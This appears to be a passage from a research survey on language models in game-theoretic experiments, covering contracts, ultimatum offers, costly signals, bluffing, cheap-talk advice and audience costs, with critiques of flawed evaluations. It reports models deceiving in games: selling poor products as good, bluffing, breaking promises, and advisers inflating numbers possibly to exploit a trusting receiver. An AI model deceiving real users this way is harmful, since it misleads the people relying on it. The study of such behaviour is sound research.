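Contracts tripled the agents' total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They raised it by 40 percent in a public goods game and by 33 percent in Harvest, where agents gather apples that grow back more slowly when few are left. But agents did worse in Harvest when they could also choose whom to contract with and for how long. The evidence is thin, with ten runs of each simple game and five of each version of Harvest. Yan and colleagues also set the models' randomness to zero, so the Prisoner's Dilemma runs may have been nearly identical.

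A newer study, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026), tests the same idea on a much larger scale, although it isn't an exact replication. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played four games, one of them the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent proposed a contract in which payments between players depended on their choices. The agents then voted for the proposals they approved of, and each could accept or decline the winning contract before play.

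On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7 without any arrangement and 80 with contracts. They averaged 59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner, which lets players retaliate but doesn't bind them. When partners changed every round and players could see one another's records, they averaged between 23 and 32.

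The proposals are better evidence of understanding than the payoffs, since one good proposal could be enough for a whole group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 81 percent of proposals would have made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did, as would 94 percent in the public goods game. The models did worse in a trust game, where the two players have different roles, with Claude's proposals working 83 percent of the time and the other models' between 50 and 67 percent. So the models could usually work out how large a payment had to be, at least in familiar games.

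Contracts can also move money from one player to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, averaged 56.

None of these studies varied the size of a penalty while keeping everything else the same. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an experimenter could compare a penalty of 1.5 for defecting with one of 2.5, applied to both players. Only the larger penalty makes cooperating the better choice for a self-interested player whatever the other does, so a model that cooperated equally often in both cases would probably be reacting to the word "penalty."

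### Promises and contracts in the same game

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, July 2026) compared binding and non-binding agreements. Two copies of a model crossed a board of colored squares, paying a chip of the matching color for each move. One player started with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue, so they could promise to pay for some of each other's moves. The six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to honor an average of 32 percent of these promises. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Haiku to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B, though a player could fail because it had run out of chips.

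In another version, the players could first negotiate a contract that a program enforced. Their joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum, and they made 38 percent fewer non-binding deals. Players who see the difference between a promise and a binding contract should behave this way. But they also had up to eight turns to negotiate the contract, which may have helped by itself. Testing the same negotiation without enforcement would have separated the two effects.

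Enforcement helps only with what a contract covers. In a third version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and another model enforced it by reading the negotiation. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both players reached their goals in 46 percent of games, compared with 61 percent without a contract and 79 percent with the program.

Both kinds of contract covered only about 1.3 moves per player on average, so the players still needed to trade. They proposed 3.0 further deals per game with the program but only 1.4 with the ordinary-language contract. When players with the ordinary-language contract declined a deal, they cited the contract 94 percent of the time, although it usually didn't cover everything they needed.

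A commitment can also enforce itself if it is written as a program that the other player can read. Such a program might cooperate only after checking that the other player's program will cooperate too. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read such commitments. The models were given the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had to predict which would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88 percent of the time when the code had no revealing strategy names and 84 percent when the researchers had scrambled every name, so it can't have relied mainly on recognizing labels such as "tit for tat."

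### The threat to turn down money

The power to commit can also make threats more dangerous. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that it could enable extortion and brinkmanship. A threat that would also hurt the threatener, like the customer's threat to complain about bad service, is hard to believe without a commitment to carry it out.

The ultimatum game has the same problem. A proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money will accept even $1, so any threat to reject it is empty, and a proposer who knows this should offer as little as possible.

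In practice, human proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent, and responders often reject low offers. A generous offer can therefore be selfish. Suppose a proposer splitting $10 thinks a responder has a 20 percent chance of accepting $1, a 60 percent chance of accepting $3, and is certain to accept $5. Offering $1 earns the proposer $1.80 on average, offering $3 earns $4.20, and offering $5 earns $5. Offering $7 earns only $3, so fear of rejection can't justify it.

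In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models in February 2026, most of them small enough to run on a notebook computer. The models played for themselves or advised a person, and the other player was a person or another AI. The amount to be split was $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. Araujo and Uhlig collected about 50 answers for each combination and separately asked the models for the smallest share they would accept.

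Average offers ranged from 7.5 percent for GPT-5 mini to 67.9 percent for Llama 3.2 3B, but these averages leave out most of what happened. The table gives approximate offers for $10 as a percentage of the total, calculated from the study's regression estimates. The last column gives the smallest share each model would accept when both players were AIs.

| Model | For itself, to an AI | For a person, to an AI | For a person, to a person | Minimum accepted |
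|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 54 | 10 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 70 | 70 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 100 | 85 | 23 |

### Forecast, fairness or mistake?

Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI 92 percent of the money when playing for itself but advised a person to offer only 7 percent. The responder was an AI both times, so a forecast of rejection can't easily explain the difference. The model also hadn't simply failed to see that the threat to reject was empty, since it advised the person to offer so little. It may just not have wanted the money for itself, which is reasonable because a program has nothing to spend it on. In that case, the dollar amounts don't measure its payoffs, and its generosity is weak evidence of how well it understands strategy.

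DeepSeek's advice looks most like a forecast of what the other side will accept. It recommended offering 10 percent to an AI and 49 percent to a person, which makes sense if people reject low offers and AIs don't. But when DeepSeek itself responded to a person's offer, it demanded about 27 percent of the $10, so it would have rejected the 10 percent it recommended offering an AI. People are more consistent, and *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) cites evidence that people who offer more also tend to demand more.

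GPT-5 mini, Gemma and the larger Llama made the opposite mistake when they advised one person on an offer to another. They recommended offering 2 percent or less of the $10, which a person would very likely reject. GPT-5 mini came closest overall to the textbook solution, but that solution applies to a responder who cares only about money. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that a proposer who followed GPT-5 mini's advice with another person would lose about 92 percent of what they could have earned.

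That estimate assumes that everyone accepts 25 percent and rejects anything less. The study uses the same assumption to conclude that models earn less than they could because they offer people too much. A proposer who is unsure of the limit may sensibly offer more than 25 percent to reduce the risk of rejection, so some of the lost money could be due to caution.

The risk of rejection can't explain how much Mistral and the smaller Llama offered. Mistral once advised a person to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to reduce that risk. But Mistral itself would usually accept a little under half, so another copy of it would usually have accepted an equal split. Very generous offers may not even be safer, since *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) notes that people often reject them as manipulative. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to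 be helpful made them too generous, but they did not compare models before and after that training.

Another test is to vary the stakes. Rejecting an offer of 10 percent costs a responder $1 when the total is $10 and $1,000 when it is $10,000, so the threat to reject should become less believable as the total rises. Four of the six models offered smaller shares at higher stakes, but only DeepSeek and the smaller Llama also lowered the share they would accept. When both players were AIs, the larger Llama's minimum rose from about 2 percent of $10 to about 53 percent of $10,000.

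Araujo and Uhlig did not include a version in which the responder had to accept the offer. That version would help to show whether a model makes an offer out of fairness or fear of rejection. If the model made the same offer in both versions, fear of rejection couldn't be the reason.

### Who would carry out the threat

Whether a threat to reject or punish is empty depends on the model making it. In *Outraged AI* (2025), GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models punished unfair splits more often than people did, and raising the cost of punishment generally discouraged them less than it discouraged people. A threat from such a model is believable because it will pay to punish even when it gains no money. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer in the ultimatum game, so it cannot make a comparably believable threat. Mood can also affect whether a model rejects an offer. In *Sparks of Rationality*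 (2026), most models rejected more unfair offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, although the payoffs were the same.

A threat must also depend on what its target does. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* describes a public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another after seeing everyone's contributions. This option raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered language models' contributions by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Calling the punishment a "fee" or a "deduction" didn't account for the drop.

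The models punished other players but chose the wrong targets. The penalty in the Prisoner's Dilemma works because a player can avoid it by cooperating. If players expect to be punished even when they contribute, the threat gives them no reason to contribute.

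## Costly signals and bluffs that can be challenged

A costly signal reveals what a player is already like, whereas penalties and contracts change what a player will want to do later. The signal can reveal this only if it costs some players more than others. Suppose a government would gain 5 if its rival believed it was resolute, and it can mobilize its army to signal resolve. Mobilizing costs a resolute government 2 and an irresolute one 8, perhaps because its coalition would split over the decision. The resolute government gains 3 overall by mobilizing, while the irresolute one would lose 3. Only the resolute government mobilizes, so the rival can infer that a government that mobilizes is resolute.

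A signal can separate two kinds of sender only if the gain from being believed is more than the signal costs one kind and less than it costs the other. The economist Michael Spence worked out this condition in 1973 for the job market. Employers can't see ability directly, but if abler students find it easier to earn a degree, the degree is evidence of ability even when it teaches nothing useful.

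| Cost if resolute | Cost if irresolute | Net gain if resolute | Net gain if irresolute | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 3 | −3 | Who is resolute |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Nothing, if both mobilize |
| 6 | 8 | −1 | −3 | Nothing, since neither mobilizes |

*Making Talk Cheap* (2025) describes how written job applications are losing their value as a signal of ability. Writing a careful application used to take effort that only more capable workers found worthwhile. Language models remove most of that effort, and the paper's economic model predicts that hiring becomes far less meritocratic without the signal.

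Meeting Spence's condition makes an informative signal possible but doesn't guarantee one. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) includes a Spence-style game in which the two kinds of sender may act differently or alike. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) explains why the better kind might prefer to act like the other. If a rival knows that 95 percent of governments are resolute, a resolute government that does nothing may already get 95 percent of the benefit of being believed, or 4.75, while mobilizing would leave it with only 3.

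A language model that declines to send a costly signal may therefore be right. A good test would change only the irresolute government's cost, from 8 to 4. Models playing that government should then be more willing to mobilize, and models playing the rival should treat mobilization as weaker evidence of resolve.

### A guarantee that costs only cheats

Few studies directly test costly signals or bluffs that can be challenged. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) tested 18 models in what it calls signaling games, but the messages cost nothing. Affonso gave no separate results for the signaling game.

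*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. It simulated an online market with GPT-4o, now an old model, as ten sellers and ten buyers. A seller could make a good product for $4 or a poor one for $2, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. The market fixed the price at $8 for anything advertised as good and $3 for anything advertised as poor. A seller therefore made a $4 profit by selling a good product honestly and $6 by selling a poor one as good.

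In a second version of the market, sellers could attach a warrant to a product, staking $8 of their own money. A buyer who received a poor product under a warrant for a good one could pay $1 to challenge the seller and collect the $8. The warrant cost an honest seller nothing, but a successful challenge turned a cheat's $6 profit into a $2 loss. If buyers challenge a share *p* of warranted fakes, each fake earns 6 − 8*p* on average, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when *p* is above a quarter. Buyers should challenge every fake, because they have already seen the product and gain $7 from each challenge.

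The number of fakes fell from an average of 45.8 per run to 14.0 when warrants were available, and honest sales of good products rose from 216 to 365. This is weaker support for the theory than it appears, because sellers didn't have to offer a warrant. The buyers bought everything on sale, so a seller could list a fake without a warrant and still earn $6. The sellers' prompt even included this calculation. Lei and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a rational seller in this market would have kept selling fakes without warrants.

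The sellers may have expected buyers to avoid products without a warrant, which would be good reasoning about signals. The prompt encouraged this reasoning by telling sellers that a warrant signals confidence to buyers and that buyers had limited budgets. The talk of truth and penalties may instead have just made the sellers more honest. Lei and colleagues don't report how often honest and dishonest sellers offered warrants, which would help distinguish these explanations.

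Their other results are a reason for caution. In separate runs, the sellers could exchange messages, and each run opened with a notice about rising fees, a price war or a loan payment due within days. None of this changed the payoffs. Without warrants, the sellers in these runs sold only 7 to 10 fakes on average, fewer than the 14 in the original market with warrants. GPT-4o's honesty as a seller could evidently change a great deal for reasons unrelated to incentives. There were also only five runs of each version.

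*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested a different signal of honesty. An expert such as a mechanic knows whether a car needs a cheap repair or an expensive one, and the customer doesn't. If the mechanic sets prices so that both earn the same profit, the customer needn't worry that greed is behind the advice. Among language models playing the expert, only those instructed to pursue their own interest set prices this way. Those given no goal, or told to value fairness or efficiency, did not. A fair-minded expert may see no need to prove its honesty, but customers can't see its instructions. Equal profits remove the temptation to cheat, so this signal is closer to tying hands than to Spence's degree.

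### When the challenger has to guess

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) introduces the Strategic Claim game. A challenger in this game has to guess whether the other player lied, whereas a buyer who challenges a warrant already knows that the seller did. In each of ten rounds, two players receive private numbers from 1 to 6, and each claims a number at least as high as its own. The higher claim earns 3 points, and a tie earns each player 1.

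Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. If the challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the claim is true, the challenger loses 2 points and the other player gains 2.

Suppose that one claim in three is a bluff. A player who challenges three such claims gains 4 points once and loses 2 points twice, and so breaks even. In general, if a share *p* of claims are bluffs, the average gain from a challenge is 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is one third. At that share, challengers are indifferent and can challenge some of the time. If bluffs were rarer, nobody would challenge and bluffing would be safe, while if they were more common, everyone would challenge and bluffing would be a mistake.

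The equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated has exactly this proportion. A player holding a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player holding a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else tells the truth. If there are 12 players, two holding each number, both players with a 6 claim 6 and so does one of the players with a 1, so one in three claims of 6 is false. The same is true of claims of 3, 4 and 5. Of the six players who hold a 1, 2 or 3, the four with a 1 or 2 bluff, so the equilibrium bluff rate for low numbers is two thirds.

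Players challenge high claims more often. This table, calculated from their equilibrium, shows what a claim is worth to an honest player and to a bluffer. It leaves out the points from a player's own challenges, which average zero.

| Claim | Chance of a challenge | Points if true | Points if a bluff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 19% | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 38% | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 56% | 3.63 | 0.25 |

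A high claim is therefore worth more to a player who can back it up, as in Spence's theory, but it is only partly a Spence signal. Making the claim carries no penalty, and a bluffer is penalized only if the opponent challenges. The penalty is also the same for a small lie as for a big one, so a player with a 5 risks as much by claiming 6 as a player with a 1 does. Most importantly, a high claim never fully separates honest players from bluffers, because challengers would stop challenging if it did.

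Mobilizing can also be partly informative. Suppose half of all governments are irresolute, and mobilizing costs a resolute government 2 and an irresolute one 4. The benefit of mobilizing is proportional to the rival's confidence that the government is resolute, up to 5 if the rival is certain. If resolute governments always mobilize and irresolute ones do so a quarter of the time, four in five mobilizing governments are resolute. The benefit is then 4, which equals the cost to an irresolute government, so an irresolute government gains nothing by mobilizing more or less often.

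### Bluffing at a steady rate

Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran their games in February 2026 with seven models, five of which gave enough usable answers to analyze. The table shows how often each bluffed when it held a 1, 2 or 3.

| Model | Bluff rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.9% |

Three of the models bluffed at close to the equilibrium rate of 66.7 percent. To find out whether they were following the equilibrium, Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted several prediction methods to 70 percent of the games and tested them on the rest. The simplest assumed that each model bluffed at its own fixed rate whatever low number it held, and it predicted the models' choices at least as well as any method based on equilibrium. Assuming a rate of two thirds worked equally well for Claude Haiku and DeepSeek,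 but only because their own rates happened to be near it.

The equilibrium's specific strategy, to bluff with a 1 or 2 and tell the truth with a 3, matched only 29 to 56 percent of the models' decisions. Claude Haiku came close to reversing it, bluffing 50 percent of the time with a 1, 82 percent with a 2 and 88 percent with a 3. Passing off a 3 as a 4 may have been easier for Haiku than passing off a 1 as a 4, although the penalty is the same. Haiku therefore didn't really bluff at a fixed rate, which was only the best of the methods tested.

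However, these mistakes lose a player few points. According to the table of expected points, a player with a 3 gets 0.25 whether it bluffs or not, while a player with a 1 or 2 gets 0.25 by bluffing and nothing by telling the truth. Against an equilibrium opponent, a model that ignored its number whenever it was 3 or lower would lose at most a quarter of a point per round. Bluffing with a 4 lowers the expected score by more than a point, so how often models do that would be better evidence of whether they understand the game, but the comparison of prediction methods covers only numbers from 1 to 3.

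Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tried a method that assumes a model is more likely to choose an option with a higher payoff. For most models, this did no better than assuming that they bluffed half the time. But the method's formula apparently still used payoffs from an earlier description of the game, in which players earned the number they claimed. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the models ignored the real payoffs.

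The real payoffs also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment can't show whether players respond to incentives. If the reward for catching a bluff rose from 4 to 10, challengers would break even when one claim in six was false, and players should bluff less, whereas a model with a fixed habit would bluff as often as before.

### Empty answers recorded as moves

The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported instead that the models' bluff rate had converged to within 4 percent of the equilibrium. Pechon-Elkins and Chun later checked the raw transcripts, found several errors, and withdrew this and other conclusions.

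The most damaging error came from a limit on the length of answers. Some models reason at length before writing anything visible, and these often reached the limit before answering. The program then recorded a claim of 1 and a threshold of 5, as if the model had chosen them, and counted the claim as honest. This happened in 99.5 percent of turns for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 86 percent for GPT-5-mini. Both models seemed almost never to bluff because most of their recorded moves were these default values.

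The equilibrium target was also wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated a bluff rate of 34.0 percent for low numbers, using payoffs that differed from those in the program. The correct rate is 66.7 percent. The old target looked plausible because the correct rate for all six numbers together happens to be 33.3 percent.

The two errors happened to cancel out. In the last two rounds, the recorded bluff rate for low numbers was 34.4 percent, almost exactly the mistaken target, but it was 51.5 percent without the empty answers. The rate without empty answers also didn't settle toward any target. It was 57 percent in the first two rounds, then 64, 60, 48 and finally 52 percent.

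Other games in the study had the same problem. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the program recorded an empty answer as a defection, which accounted for 78 percent of Kimi's moves. The first version had described Kimi as timing its defections strategically. In an auction, the program replaced missing bids with the equilibrium bid, so a model that hadn't answered appeared to bid perfectly.

The silent models distorted their opponents' results too. Models that beat them in Strategic Claim got ratings 43 to 176 points too high. The corrected ratings leave out these games, but the bluff rates of the five remaining models still seem to include them. An opponent that always claims 1 and challenges only claims of 5 or more can't punish a bluff of 4 or less. Some of the bluffing in those games may therefore have been a sensible response to a fixed rule rather than to another model's decisions.

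### Three wordings of the same game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also tested whether the description of the game mattered. Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each played against copies of themselves with three versions of the instructions, all with the same rules. The original described the game in terms of claims, bluffs and challenges, a formal version used academic language, and a minimal version listed little more than the payoffs.

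According to the first version of the paper, bluffing disappeared under the new wordings. This was another error, which occurred because the records for those games lacked a field the analysis needed and the program reported the missing data as a bluff rate of zero. The corrected results reverse the finding.

| Model | Original | Formal | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8% | 58.9% | 57.7% |
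| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9% | 67.4% | 65.0% |

Each figure comes from ten games and about 100 decisions with low numbers, which is enough to rule out chance as the cause of GPT-4o-mini's jump. A researcher who had used only the original wording would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini was unusually honest. Either of the other two wordings would have suggested that it bluffed slightly more often than Haiku.

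The cause is less clear, because the wordings differed in two other ways. Only the original used the word "bluff," with a worked example. GPT-4o-mini may have avoided bluffing because the word made bluffing sound dishonest. The new versions also showed the range of allowed claims each round, such as 2 to 6 for a player with a 2. The original always gave the range as 1 to 6 and explained separately that players couldn't claim less than their number. The changing range may have made the higher claims more prominent. Separating these explanations would require one test that adds the word "bluff" to the minimal version and another that removes the changing range.

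Haiku's steady rate may mean that it responded only to the rules, or just that it tended to bluff about 59 percent of the time.

### Advice that costs nothing

A claim can carry some information even if nobody can challenge it. In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of cheap talk, an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1 and sends a free message to someone who must choose an action. For example, a contractor might know how much a homeowner should spend on repairs, measured on that scale. The homeowner wants to spend that amount, but the contractor wants them to spend 0.12 more.

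If the homeowner believed every number, the contractor would always add 0.12. A homeowner who expected this would subtract 0.12, so the contractor would add more, and precise numbers would stop being believable. Vague messages avoid this problem. In the most informative equilibrium, the contractor says only whether the right amount is below or above 0.26, and the homeowner spends 0.13 if told "below" and 0.63 if told "above". A contractor who knows that the right amount is exactly 0.26 wants the homeowner to spend 0.38, which is halfway between 0.13 and 0.63, and so has no preference between the messages. The contractor prefers to say "below" if the right amount is lower than 0.26 and "above" if it is higher.

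An adviser can be more precise when its interests conflict less with those of the person it advises. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, June 2026) compared eight models with this prediction, using 39,569 messages. It scored messages on a scale from 0, if they revealed nothing about the number, to 1, if they revealed which of 20 equal ranges contained it. The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B because it too often ignored the required format.

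| How much more the adviser wants | Messages in the equilibrium | Predicted score | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the conflict grew, which theory predicts, but they always revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. They typically stated the true number plus the amount they wanted to add. When the conflict was smallest, 99.5 percent of the numbers they stated were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or telling them that honesty was important, barely changed how much they revealed.

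Hasani Balyani and colleagues assumed a receiver who had learned what each message usually meant and would subtract the exaggeration, so the adviser would gain nothing from it. But the models weren't told in the prompt that the receiver would do this, or even that the receiver knew about the conflict. A receiver who took the number at face value would do exactly what the adviser wanted. The models may therefore have been trying to exploit a trusting listener, which is the only thing the liars in Taylor and Bergen's Matching Pennies games could have been doing.

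Some models could reproduce the equilibrium when told how many intervals it had. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, depending on the size of the conflict, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65 to 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often. The four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never did.

The formula for these intervals is standard and probably in the training data, so the researchers also gave the models a false number of intervals, higher than any equilibrium allows. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated a correct interval in 9 to 35 percent of its messages. GPT-5.5 did this at most 2 percent of the time, and instead sent labels such as "Interval 9." Gemini's answers are some evidence that it could work out the equilibrium, while GPT-5.5 may have only applied a formula to whatever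 number it received.

This study also nearly reached the wrong conclusion because a program misread answers. The program took the first number in each message as the adviser's report, so it read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. When the conflict was smallest, GPT-5.5 stated one of the seven correct intervals in 80 percent of its messages, but the program treated it as using only two. The researchers found the mistake by checking the messages themselves.

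None of the models used the equilibrium without the hint, but in this setting using it would have made their results worse. With a conflict of 0.12, an adviser whose receiver has learned its habits loses 0.0144 on average by revealing everything and 0.0496 by using the equilibrium's two vague messages. The hint made the models' own results worse in 29 of 32 comparisons. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore conclude that the experiment can't show what these models would do if being vague gave them better results.

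## Audience costs

A leader who threatens war in public may find it hard to back down, because people at home will punish a retreat. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) built a theory of believable threats on this idea. Failing to carry out such a threat brings a penalty, unlike breaking a promise in the Diner's Dilemma.

Suppose a leader has ordered a rival to leave a border province, and the rival has refused. War is worth −4 to the leader, and dropping the threat would lose the leader support at home. If that loss is worth −3, the leader drops the threat, since −3 is better than −4. If it is worth −5, the leader fights. A rival who knows these numbers can ignore the threat in the first case but not in the second, although war is equally bad for the leader in both.

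In Fearon's model, the penalty for backing down grows as a public confrontation goes on. A leader might face a penalty of 3 for retreating in the first week and 5 after a month of speeches. The side whose public punishes retreat more heavily is less likely to back down. Fearon expected this to help democracies, because their threats should be easier to believe.

### Paying later or paying now

An audience cost works differently from a sunk cost, such as the price of moving troops to the border. The table gives the leader's payoffs after the rival refuses, leaving aside any military advantage from the troops.

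| Cost | Fight | Back down | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0 | Back down |
| 3 for backing down | −4 | −3 | Back down |
| 5 for backing down | −4 | −5 | Fight |
| 5 spent at the outset | −9 | −5 | Back down |

Spending 5 at the start lowers both of the leader's payoffs equally, so it gives the leader no new reason to fight. It can only show the rival what kind of leader would spend that much. A player who has learned only that costs make threats credible would get the last row wrong.

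Audience costs can also reveal resolve by discouraging bluffs. Suppose the rival doesn't know how the leader feels about war. Suppose also that winning the dispute is worth 2 and that half of all rivals give way to a threat they believe. A leader who would back down if defied gains 1 − *c*/2 on average from a believed threat, where *c* is the penalty for backing down. Bluffing therefore gains 0.5 if the penalty is 1 and loses 0.5 if it is 3. With a penalty of 3, this leader makes no threat, so a rival who hears a threat can infer that the leader would fight.

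Sawada and colleagues compare tying hands with sinking costs. If a government can create a penalty large enough to stop bluffing or to force itself to fight, tying hands is better for it because it suffers no penalty when the threat works. If the penalty is too small for either, governments with little resolve bluff. Rivals then sometimes challenge a government that turns out to be serious, and wars are more common than with sunk costs. In that case, sinking costs is better for the government if low resolve is common enough.

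The example also shows the danger of a large penalty. If winning the dispute were worth 10 instead of 2, the leader would gain 3 on average by making a threat with a penalty of 5, but half of those threats would end in a war the leader didn't want.

### How people punish a retreat

Any test of whether language models can predict audience costs needs human results for comparison. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence of these costs by putting experiments inside opinion surveys. Respondents read about a country that invaded its neighbor, and the American president either stayed out or threatened to use force and then didn't. Approval was 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat than after staying out. The penalty grew with the level of escalation and was especially clear among politically active people.

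That result doesn't show whether the penalty is large enough to matter. Trager and Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz didn't compare the political penalty for backing down with the penalty for going to war. Penalties of 3 and 5 would both count as audience costs in a survey, but only the penalty of 5 would make the leader in the example fight.

Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, came closer to the leader's actual choice. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in 2014 and varied both what the president said and what the president did. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information, with the agreement of military experts. These are the percentages who approved:

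| President's statement | Used force | Didn't use force |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened to use force | 53 | 29 |
| Threatened, then cited new information | not tested | 65 |
| Promised to stay out | 41 | 51 |
| Promised to stay out, then cited new information | 51 | not tested |

The president lost 22 points for making an empty threat, compared with staying out all along, and 12 points for breaking a promise to stay out, compared with carrying out a threat. The table also shows how a threat ties a president's hands. Compared with holding back, using force lost the president 10 points after a promise to stay out but gained 24 after a threat. However, respondents weren't told how many people died or who won, so they may have approved of a war they imagined would go well.

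A president who cited the new information when backing out got 65 percent approval, more than one who carried out the threat. The information therefore undid the commitment, like the spare steering wheel in Chicken. If a leader can find a respectable excuse for backing out, a rival should doubt the threat even when the public dislikes bluffing.

Audience costs also appear outside the United States. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated the basic experiment in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, with about 3,000 attentive respondents in each. Empty threats lowered approval in all seven countries. The drop averaged 0.66 points on the approval scale, about half the 1.36 points in the original study, and ranged from 0.29 in India to 0.91 in Germany. But all seven countries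 are democracies, so the replication couldn't test Fearon's view that democracies have an advantage.

For audience costs to make a threat credible, the adversary must also recognize them. Fearon's article used Kennedy's televised speech on the blockade of Cuba as an example, yet some historical work suggests that Khrushchev gave little attention to American domestic politics. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, therefore asked 1,404 Americans to imagine being the target of a threat. In the scenario, a foreign country either threatened to remove an American military base by force or made no threat, and it took no action in either case. Respondents estimated whether that country's people approved of their leader.

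Respondents expected approval to be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat. The expected drop was 27.1 points in a democracy and 30.0 in a dictatorship, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Before learning how the crisis ended, respondents also judged an attack more likely if the country had made a threat, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship.

These results are evidence against a democratic advantage, at least as ordinary Americans perceive it. They are weaker evidence that audience costs made the threat believable, because the experiment didn't vary the size of the penalty. A threat might worry people simply because countries that threaten an attack are more likely to want one.

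### Predicting the public with a language model

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model can predict audience costs specifically. The nearest evidence comes from attempts to predict survey experiments in general. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4, now an old model, answer as a range of simulated Americans, and compared its average answers across experimental conditions.

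GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), reported a correlation of 0.85. Memorization alone can't explain the correlation, because it stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted by the end of the model's training data.

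However, GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. A correlation doesn't show this kind of error, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. The error could reverse a conclusion about audience costs. If a war is worth −4 to a leader and the real penalty for backing down is 3, the leader would back down, but a model that predicts a penalty of 6 would wrongly imply that the leader would fight.

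Models may also predict differences that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that weren't significant in people. The comparison of democracies and dictatorships by Takei and colleagues is therefore a useful test, because a model that had learned Fearon's theory might confidently predict larger penalties for democracies and be wrong about these respondents.

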